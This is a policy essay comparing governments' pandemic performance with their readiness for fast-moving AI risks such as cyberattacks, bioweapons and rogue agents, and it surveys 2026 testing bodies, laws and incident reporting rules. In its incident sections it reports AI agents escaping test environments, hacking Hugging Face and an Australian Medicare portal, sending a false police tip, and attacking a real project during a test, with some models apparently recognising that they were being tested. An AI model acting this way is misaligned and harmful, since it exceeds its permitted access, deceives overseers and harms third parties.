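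General state capacity matters most when the comparison includes very weak states. By July 2022 Haiti had fully vaccinated 1% of its people and the Democratic Republic of the Congo 2%, and any sensible measure of capacity would have put both countries near the bottom in 2019. The same measure would have put Japan and the United Kingdom near the top, but it would not have predicted which would vaccinate first. Among capable states, particular skills, urgency and political choices seem to decide which do better.

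Planning may be one of these separate skills. Vaccaro, Hale and Petherick, in *COVID-19 vaccination policies around the world* (2026), measured how finely governments ranked groups such as nurses, teachers and refugees for early vaccination. More capable states had more detailed plans, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for democracy, which did predict detail. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that choosing priorities is ultimately political, so capacity may matter more for carrying out a plan than for writing it. If they are right, a government could deliver vaccines well but set only rough priorities, or the reverse.

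### Having a capacity and using it

Some of the United States' pandemic capacity in 2020 existed only on paper. The national stockpile had about 35 million N95 masks, 1% of the 3.5 billion that Tabarrok estimates health workers and first responders needed, and many were more than ten years old, according to Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025). An inspection would have revealed these problems, but a questionnaire that asks only whether a country has a stockpile would have missed them.

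Other capacity existed but went unused. American laboratories were among the best in the world, but Ledesma and colleagues point out that early official rules slowed the deployment of diagnostic equipment, states adopted different strategies, and officials gave mixed messages. The index's makers likewise wrote on their blog that "capacity alone is insufficient if that capacity isn't fully leveraged".

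That is a fair defense of the index, and it is why Fukuyama adds leadership to his list. But it makes the theory harder to test, because anyone can explain a capable state's failure afterwards by saying it did not use its capacity. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring use before a crisis, for example by timing how long a government takes to approve a test, trace a hundred contacts or deliver masks in an exercise. The index includes an item on exercises. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, countries that scored better on this item had fewer excess deaths after adjustment for income, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

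## What carries over from a pandemic to fast-moving AI risks?

Three dangers from advanced AI could test governments as suddenly as the coronavirus did, because the harm could spread within days. One is a large cyberattack. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a single day (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Chatham House, 2026). WannaCry did not need AI, but Posner, in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, describes Anthropic's AI model Mythos as able to find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks, power grids and governments.

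A second danger is AI help with biological weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI systems with a virologist's skills would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A third is that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, may act outside their instructions. An agent might break into other organisations' systems, or copy itself to rented computers where its developer cannot switch it off.

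An engineered virus would cause a pandemic once released, so most of the evidence on capacity, trust and regime type applies to it directly. It could also spread faster than governments are used to. The omicron variant infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The comparison is looser for cyberattacks and AI agents operating outside human control, but in any of these emergencies a government must detect the danger early, decide what to do, carry out the decision, convince the people whose cooperation it needs, and change course if it was wrong.

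### Krakovna, Fukuyama and their critics

In 2020, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the coronavirus pandemic with a slow AI takeoff, a gradual transition to powerful AI, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Krakovna used a definition in which the world economy doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Some people consider a slow takeoff safer because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem.

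Krakovna argued that governments mostly wasted their advantages against COVID-19. They had seen SARS but did not apply its lessons to a virus that spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as no worse than flu.

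That describes Europe and America better than East Asia, where several governments had learned from SARS. Countries hurt by an earlier virus were often the best prepared, which suggests that governments may need a painful AI incident of their own before they prepare.

Critics replied that most governments took about two months to act in 2020, and that a slow takeoff would allow years. They also argued that developers can aim to keep dangerous AI out of use, whereas nobody can stop new viruses from emerging. Krakovna answered that governments can make pandemics less likely too, for example through stricter laboratory safety, but she was not very confident in the analogy. The point about time is a good one for decisions on how to develop AI, but it doesn't apply to an attack like WannaCry, which spread around the world in a day. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later essay, made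 the same comparison using the whole pandemic, but it deliberately ignored the specific features of AI, and what carries over depends on those.

Fukuyama told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that institutions always adapt late to new technology and that the lag will be bigger with AI because it moves faster. His main worry is delegation. Readers of the magazine Persuasion quoted his argument that organisations have to delegate authority but risk losing control when they do, and cannot maximise both autonomy and control. In the podcast episode *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, he predicted that people would delegate too much to machines. His worry about delegation resembles his view of emergency powers in the pandemic.

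The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan objected, in a comment at Persuasion, that AI systems have no desires and cannot go rogue in the ordinary sense. He thought the danger came from people misusing them, and that defenders could use the same tools as attackers. He also expected agents to take 10 to 20 years to mature, which proved too slow. By 2026 agents were escaping their developers' controls often enough for LawAI, a legal research institute, to hold a public discussion of the failures. His point about defenders is stronger. If he is right, much depends on how quickly hospitals and power companies adopt those tools, which is partly a question of capacity.

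### Seeing the danger early

The first evidence of a new disease appears in clinics, where any doctor who treats several unusual cases of pneumonia may notice it, as doctors in Wuhan did. Governments have also agreed to warn one another. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report signs of an outbreak within a fixed time.

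The first evidence of a dangerous AI capability usually appears inside a company. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, it delayed the public release and shared the model with more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, so they could fix the flaws the model found. A government without its own testers had to rely on what the company told it. Most governments are in that position. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 40% of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for testing AI systems and auditing their safety.

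The dependence on companies varies by risk. Ransomware victims notice at once because they can't open their files. But if a model helps someone design a biological virus, the only early trace may be in the developer's records, and clinics will see nothing until people fall ill. A strong public health service still helps then, but it can't give the early warning that those records might have given.

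A government needs staff who understand the information and a legal right to obtain it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any critical incidents. He argues that lawmakers can then target risks that have appeared, since rules written too early may miss the most important ones. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says voluntary reports have proven insufficient and calls for mandatory reporting.

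### Hiding bad news

Officials in Wuhan silenced doctors, and about half the world's governments misreported their COVID-19 deaths. AI companies also have motives for secrecy, since a serious incident can lead to lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, which came to light only later, as an example of the risk of underreporting.

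Sen thought a free press kept rulers from ignoring famine. A free press helps less when the bad news is in a private company's records, which journalists have no right to see. Employees can still talk, and doing so is safer in a democracy. AI may widen that difference in safety. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Maria Nagawa argues that officials who leak or refuse to cooperate have long protected democracy, and that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root them out.

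A capable state might also make failures less visible without meaning to. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) checked whether a public database of AI failures contained any incident from each of ten rich democracies in each year from 2016 to 2024. For each 0.1 rise in a country's score on an index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1, an incident was about 10 percentage points less likely to appear the following year. Niu's explanation is that smooth digital administrations deal with errors internally, so fewer become public scandals.

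The evidence for this is thin. The margin of error includes zero effect, and a second version of the test relies on only six countries. The database also records failures by private companies, and it isn't obvious why online public services would keep those out of it. Better administrations may simply have had fewer failures. Reported COVID-19 deaths were ambiguous in the same way.

### Deciding before everyone agrees

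In March 2020 officials could at least watch the number of cases double. With AI, experts may disagree about where a dangerous threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it. Mengesha cites experiments, modeled on climate change, in which players contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapses when players don't know how much the fund needs, even if they want to cooperate.

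Preparing for the most likely disaster is not enough. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that spreads before symptoms appear. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends building abilities that would help in many scenarios. *Radical Optionality* similarly proposes that governments first build strong regulators with flexible powers and access to information, and decide later what to regulate. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) also favors adaptable rules, which it says require stronger policy capacity.

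A lack of legal powers is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for the pandemic in 2020, when most governments could already close schools and borders. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the American government stretches laws written for other industries to cover frontier AI. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* uses the analogy of a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, where a company warns that its new cancer cure is lethal at a slightly higher dose.

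In 2026, the American government invoked export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. This supports Fukuyama's claim that democracies have powerful executives too. It also worried a reader of Fukuyama's column in Persuasion, who feared that democracies that control AI by emergency decree will come to govern like autocracies.

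More capacity won't necessarily lead to better decisions. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, expects that agencies with powerful AI tools and unchanged incentives may produce better-looking justifications for the decisions they would have made anyway. He proposes making agencies answer for outcomes. The American response to COVID-19 is a reason to take his argument seriously.

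### Carrying out the decision

COVID-19 policies needed the cooperation of millions of people. An order to withhold a dangerous AI model would go to a handful of companies, so it would take far fewer officials to enforce. But partial compliance would protect the public much less. A lockdown that 80% of people obey still slows a virus, whereas if four of five developers withhold a dangerous capability and the fifth releases it, the public faces almost all of the danger.

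Mengesha and colleagues point out that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces that restraint. Developers have published thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards, but the thresholds differ, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. Checking this takes a few highly expert staff. The usual indices of state capacity, which use data on tax revenue and police numbers, would probably not show whether a government has them.

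To find out what else a government would need, Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios covering AI-assisted biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to concentrate power. They listed 65 tasks that governments might have to do and rated 13 of them on whether a competent government could do the task in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could take its place. Existing institutions could do several of the tasks in biological and cyber emergencies. They were much less ready for loss of control, where some scenarios required 12 of the 13 tasks at once, with no substitute for any of them.

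A response that needs so many abilities at once is fragile. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of having any given ability ready, and the abilities are unrelated. The chance that all are ready is 73% (0.9³) if the response needs three and 28% (0.9¹²) if it needs twelve. If the abilities instead all come from one general quality of government, a state that has one will probably have the rest, and the chance could be as high as 90%. The pandemic evidence points to something in between, since part of state capacity seems to be general and part specific to the task.

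The ratings are weak evidence. The researchers assigned them, with at most two ratings per judgement, and say they do not hold the results strongly. They also imagined a generally competent government and did not assess any real one. Still, ordinary state capacity plausibly helps more against biological attacks and cyberattacks, for which institutions already exist, than against an AI agent that has escaped control.

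Defending everyone else against a cyberattack is more like a vaccination campaign. The WannaCry ransomware exploited a known flaw with a fairly simple fix, yet it disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Fukuyama makes a similar point about water in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*. He says poor cities know what a good water system looks like, but residents won't pay more, unions fear for jobs, and armed gangs profit from the shortage. Even a superintelligent machine could not overcome that opposition. Likewise, if an AI model found every flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital would still have to pay for the repairs and install them.

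### Being believed

In the *Lancet* study, trust between people had the strongest link with fewer infections, probably because it affected everyday behaviour. That kind of trust matters much less when a government is dealing with a few companies, where the important thing is whether each company believes its rivals will also hold back. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. With so few companies, inspections can partly replace the trust that neighbours rely on.

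Some AI emergencies would still require the public to cooperate. After the release of an engineered virus, people would again have to decide whether to accept masks, tests and vaccines. During a long banking failure, they would have to believe officials who said their savings were safe. AI may already have weakened trust in officials. In RealClearBooks' *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), Fukuyama describes an Instagram feed full of building collapses and celebrity confessions that never happened, and expects such fakes to undermine trust in institutions further. Writers for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) fear that AI agents will flood public debate until real people abandon it. If they are right, trust surveys from before 2022 overstate how much cooperation a government could expect now.

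People's trust in experts also depends on the kind of crisis. The Chatham House paper attributes the poor international response to COVID-19 partly to disputes over the virus's origin and the politicisation of expertise. During WannaCry, by contrast, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was credible enough to coordinate the response although it was new. Even then, some hospitals shut down their computers as a precaution because central advice had come too late. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that responses to narrow technical crises are easier to coordinate. That may not hold for an AI attack whose origin is disputed or that governments can blame on a particular country's company, because such an attack would share the features that made cooperation on COVID-19 hard.

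### Changing course

The coronavirus came in waves, which gave governments repeated chances to improve. In a later comment on her post, Krakovna said she thought governments had generally responded faster to omicron than to the original virus. But she noted that Britain had delayed its lockdown against the alpha variant for fear of cancelling Christmas, and that Britain and Canada banned travel because of omicron when it was already spreading at home.

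Some AI disasters might not allow a second attempt. Mengesha argues that more severe harm and shorter response times make learning by doing undesirable or infeasible. AI harms also cross the boundaries between agencies, as when a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. The argument against learning by doing is strongest for an engineered pandemic, or for an agent that has spread beyond anyone's control. It is weakest for ordinary cyberattacks, which are frequent and mostly limited, so governments can learn from them. After WannaCry, for example, the British government centralised its response to cyber emergencies.

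If the first response to an AI emergency decides the outcome, democracies gain less from open criticism, which Knutsen and Kolvani expected to correct government mistakes. The emergency might be over before criticism has any effect. Preparation then matters more, and elected governments may be bad at it if Stasavage is right that voters reward relief after a disaster but not prevention.

Past crises also suggest that preparation matters. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments coordinated better in the 2008 financial crisis than against COVID-19 because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already had the authority and expertise. The Option Space, which reviews earlier disasters, likewise concludes that international cooperation depends on conditions in place before a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers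 and government agencies say in advance what they would do in particular scenarios, and could lose money if they failed to act. His plan includes drills, which matter because capacity that exists on paper can fail in practice, as some of America's did in 2020.

### Few hosts, many victims

A government's results against COVID-19 depended heavily on its own policies, so researchers could learn from comparing 177 countries. But very few governments can act against AI risks at their source. The United States and China dominate the industry, as another chapter of the Chatham House paper explains, and it is easier to cut off an AI system's computing power in the country where the computers are.

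A comparison of countries can miss the benefit of preventing a shared disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government fails to stop a dangerous release and the resulting cyberattack hits 100 countries. Fifty capable states lose $1 billion each and fifty weak ones lose $3 billion each, for a total of $200 billion. A regression would correctly find that capacity saved each capable state $2 billion. If every weak state had been capable, the world would have lost $100 billion. If the host government had stopped the release, the world would have lost nothing, but the regression would not measure that benefit because every country faced the same attack.

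The pandemic evidence on average effects is therefore most useful to countries that host no frontier developers and must withstand whatever happens elsewhere. It is much less useful to the two main hosts. Comparing their results after an AI disaster would test the effect of regime type no better than comparing their death counts did in spring 2020.

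## Which governments are equipped to manage fast-moving AI risks?

As of December 2026, no government is well prepared for everything an AI emergency would demand: seeing the danger early, choosing a response, carrying it out, being believed and changing course. The United States has authority over most of the leading developers but mainly asks them to cooperate. The European Union can legally compel them to cooperate but has few staff to check their claims. Britain has a strong testing institute with no power to block a release. China can keep a model off its own market, though its checks have focused on political content. South Korea and Singapore have very capable administrations but little power over the companies that matter most.

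### Who can test a model?

| | Testing body | Size | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); National Security Agency for cyber abilities | CAISSI has $10 million a year | Voluntary, up to 30 days before outsiders get a model |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement with companies |
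| European Union | AI Office | 36 people in its evaluation unit | Legal right since August 2026 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration; a network of universities and laboratories | Spread across existing institutions | Security assessment before a public launch |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, inside a state research institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Mostly by agreement |
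| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at a university centre | Centre founded with S$50 million in 2022 | By agreement with companies |

The American center is small and unsettled. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now also runs the center. The center has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The center still does some work. In late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a new test the center made with the company Scale AI to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry.

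The center's independence is in doubt too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics or the industry's wishes could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The center could gain both and still lose the freedom to publish bad news.

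The $10 million understates what the American government can do, because some of its best technical staff work elsewhere. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Developers may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Nobody outside the government can judge how well this works, because the tests are classified. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, and the order sets up no comparable process for biological weapons or for agents that act outside their instructions.

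The NSA sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody with the relevant expertise can catch the NSA's mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models independently. Those centers already hold the necessary clearances and don't depend on money from the developers. The main drawback is that the extra step would take time out of an already short window.

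Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 and depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. It has had unusually deep access, including to models with some safeguards switched off, but a company could stop cooperating at any time without breaking any law.

The EU's position is roughly the reverse. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people just before it gained the power to demand access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may not be hopelessly few, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a thorough evaluation took six people two months, the unit could finish 36 a year if it did nothing else. But each large company releases several models a year, and the unit would have to drop planned work to investigate an incident.

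China tests AI models mainly through its licensing system. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The accompanying technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its first risk category is content that violates "core socialist values". This gives officials plenty of practice at examining models, though not necessarily for the abilities that would matter in an emergency. A separate government framework, revised in September 2025, discusses biological misuse and loss of control, but it is only guidance.

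### Who can demand answers or stop a release?

The EU has the widest formal powers among the democracies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million.

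The Commission started using these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far it has only asked questions and issued warnings, and it may be unwilling to recall a model that millions of Europeans use for work.

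The law may also not cover the incidents that prompted the questions. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern agents that broke into other organisations during the summer. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. But Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. The doubt is reasonable, since the Act mainly governs models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI's agent escaped from an internal test.

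China's rules have a similar gap. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. So the two governments with the strongest powers over releases are weakest before a release, when several of the 2026 incidents took place.

The American federal approach is voluntary by design. The June order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. In August the leading companies agreed to a framework for government review of their models, but the text is private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers are unhappy about the secrecy. By 10 September the White House still had not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

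At the end of that month, Trump and the heads of several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page accord. It calls for companies to hire external auditors, send the auditors' reports to an independent board committee, keep an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and monitor models for dangerous abilities during training as well as after release (The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026)). These are sensible requests, and monitoring during training covers a period that European and Chinese law mostly leaves out. But Trump called the document "morally binding", and the administration has not said how it will check compliance.

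The federal government still has the power to act, as it showed when it used export controls on Anthropic's most powerful model, but it has chosen not to build a standing system of legal controls.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The science ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. Such a fine would matter little to a frontier developer, but Korean companies may take the ministry's orders more seriously because it also awards contracts and research money.

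Britain and Singapore have relied on voluntary cooperation. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. Singapore publishes detailed voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents in January 2026, and uses existing laws for harms such as fraud and cyberattacks.

### Who has to report an incident, and how fast?

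Governments that depend on companies for information can at least require them to report when something goes wrong. Reporting deadlines range from one hour to 15 days, and the shortest mostly apply to parties other than the AI developer.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier AI developers | 72 hours |
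| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| South Korea, network law | Online service providers that suffer a breach | 24 hours |
| China, cybersecurity rules of November 2025 | Network operators | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| Singapore, Cybersecurity Act | Owners of critical infrastructure | 2 hours |

The Asian rules in the table are written for victims of cyberattacks. They would help a government detect a fast attack like WannaCry, but they would help much less when an agent quietly reads files or a developer discovers in its own records that a model has misbehaved.

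California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers and requires the largest ones to summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November that New York will apply its shorter deadline to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days allowed to report it. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers theft of a model that leads to injury, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Based on the public facts, an agent that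 reads a foreign government's files without hurting anyone would not trigger the 15-day reporting deadline.

A government that wants early warnings of AI risks has to ask about near misses as well as deaths. A virus is easiest to contain while it has infected few people, and an AI incident that has already killed someone is a late warning. There are still good reasons to define reportable incidents narrowly, since a small office that received a report every time an agent ignored an instruction could miss the one that mattered.

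### How governments handled the incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI disclosed its own failure, unlike Chinese officials in Wuhan. The official responses then took weeks or months.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the announcement. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).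 OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

Bonta's public nuisance claim relies on an old legal tool and is a good example of what Ramzanali and Lenhart describe, a government stretching laws written for other purposes. It might still work. A court order would bind OpenAI in a way the White House accord does not, and regulators could learn a lot from evidence produced for a trial. But a lawsuit is too slow to stop an attack that spreads in a day, and it could punish a company for disclosing its failure, which would give others a reason to keep quiet.

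Australia's experience is more worrying because its own systems were breached. In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He raised the case at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, while officials looked into whether the agent had affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

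Australia is a rich democracy with a competent civil service, and came fourth on the 2019 Global Health Security Index. This general capacity did not help it detect the Medicare breach, which it learned about from a foreign company. The company was responsible for some of the delay, but emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the matter also moved slowly within the government. Albanese's complaint to Altman was reasonable, but it was also about the strongest response immediately available to him.

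In the smallest of these cases, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police marked it as spam. According to an October report in Fortune, they objected to the two months it took to detect and report the incident. The delay matters because the harm was slight and nobody was hiding a disaster, yet for weeks neither the company nor the police noticed that a machine had given false information to murder investigators. A national testing institute is also unlikely to look for such incidents at a city police force.

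In July, Britain's AISI ran a test with internet access on and some safeguards off, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, that no harm resulted. It also replayed the scenario to find out why the model attacked. Telling the model that its target was real and unrelated to the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how far their better behavior would carry over to ordinary use.

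The incident makes the institute look less safe as a place to run dangerous tests, but better able to correct itself. Its staff were skilled enough to reconstruct the failure, and it published an account that embarrassed it. Knutsen and Kolvani expected this kind of open correction from democracies. The American center, though also in a democracy, has stopped publishing.

### What leaders have done with the capacity they have

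The United States changed direction more than the other five. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order calling for developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The administration then tried to minimise regulation, including by the states. It changed course because Anthropic decided in April 2026 to limit the release of Mythos, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

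Even then the president hesitated. In May he cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, and in June he signed the final version without a ceremony (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Congress has moved toward more support. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would put the testing center into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). If enacted, the bill would make the center harder for any president to dismantle, but so far it has only passed one committee.

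The June order did more for defense than for oversight. It gave agencies 30 days to speed up the protection of federal systems and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. If the main danger is ordinary cyberattacks, the order may be the most useful thing any of the six governments did that year. The order alone doesn't show whether small hospitals received any help, because that depends on how officials carried it out.

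Elsewhere the changes were smaller. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped its work on bias to concentrate on crime and national security, but kept the institute's budget. The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, while the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. South Korea and Singapore have continued to promote the AI industry and regulate it lightly.

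Recording these choices now is worthwhile because, after a serious attack, commentators will find it easy to credit the leaders of whichever countries escape with prudence.

### Do people trust their governments to regulate AI?

Two surveys found that fewer than half of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, though they disagree on how many. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 55%. In the United States 44% did and 47% did not. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports an Ipsos survey of 30 countries in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore.

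Part of the gap between 44% and 31% probably comes from differences in question wording and samples, since Ipsos interviews people online. Pew also found that 54% of Republicans trusted the US to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. So the figures partly measure how people feel about whoever holds power, and the American number could change sharply after an election even if the quality of the regulators stayed the same.

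Pew also found that a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. In an emergency that crossed borders, most people elsewhere might not believe an American or Chinese agency that announced a model was safe, or that it was the source of an attack.

Public trust would matter most after the release of an engineered virus, when the United States would start with less of it than Singapore. Singapore's high trust is partly a response to good government, but its ruling party has never lost power, and some respondents may be careful about what they tell a survey. Pew's survey of 25 countries did not include China.

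### What the readiness rankings measure

The best-known ranking is the Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its 2024 edition put the United States first out of 188 countries, followed by Singapore, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom. China came 23rd. The index does not score the EU as a whole.

The index measures how ready a government is to use AI in public services, so it isn't a forecast of who would manage an AI emergency best. It combines about 40 indicators of the government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. A country gains points for a national AI strategy, a large software industry and good internet connections. None of these would show a minister whether an AI agent had broken into a hospital's computer systems, and a country that uses AI in more of its public services may have more to lose from an attack.

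The indicators also include World Bank scores for government effectiveness and regulatory quality. The government effectiveness score predicted pandemic deaths better than the whole Global Health Security Index did, so the ranking probably contains some information about general competence. But that information is hard to separate from information about how many technology companies a country has.

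China's position depends heavily on what an index counts. The 2024 Global AI Index, by the British news company Tortoise Media, placed China second, behind the United States and ahead of Singapore, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea. It gives more weight to research, investment and talent than the index that placed China 23rd. Neither index measures how fast Chinese officials could shut down a dangerous model.

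The Global Health Security Index also ranked the United States first, in October 2019. Both indices credit a country for resources that its government might not use. Oxford Insights also published its 2024 ranking before CAISSI lost its directors and stopped publishing. A useful measure would record how long a government takes to get access to a model, reach a decision about it and enforce that decision.

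### The case for the four smaller players

Each of the other four governments has something the two large hosts lack. The EU has the best claim to legal authority. Developers want access to its market of about 450 million people, so they have a reason to answer its questions even when their laboratories are in California. It has also shown that a regulator can act within weeks of getting its powers. But it would struggle to decide quickly on a recall, because the recall would affect 27 countries and companies would probably go to court.

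Britain's advantage is its knowledge of AI models. Its AI institute has had access to several companies' models for three years, so it can tell ministers things that a regulator with stronger powers but no such experience could not. The institute could earn the credibility that Britain's cybersecurity agency had during WannaCry, but it would need the companies to keep giving it access.

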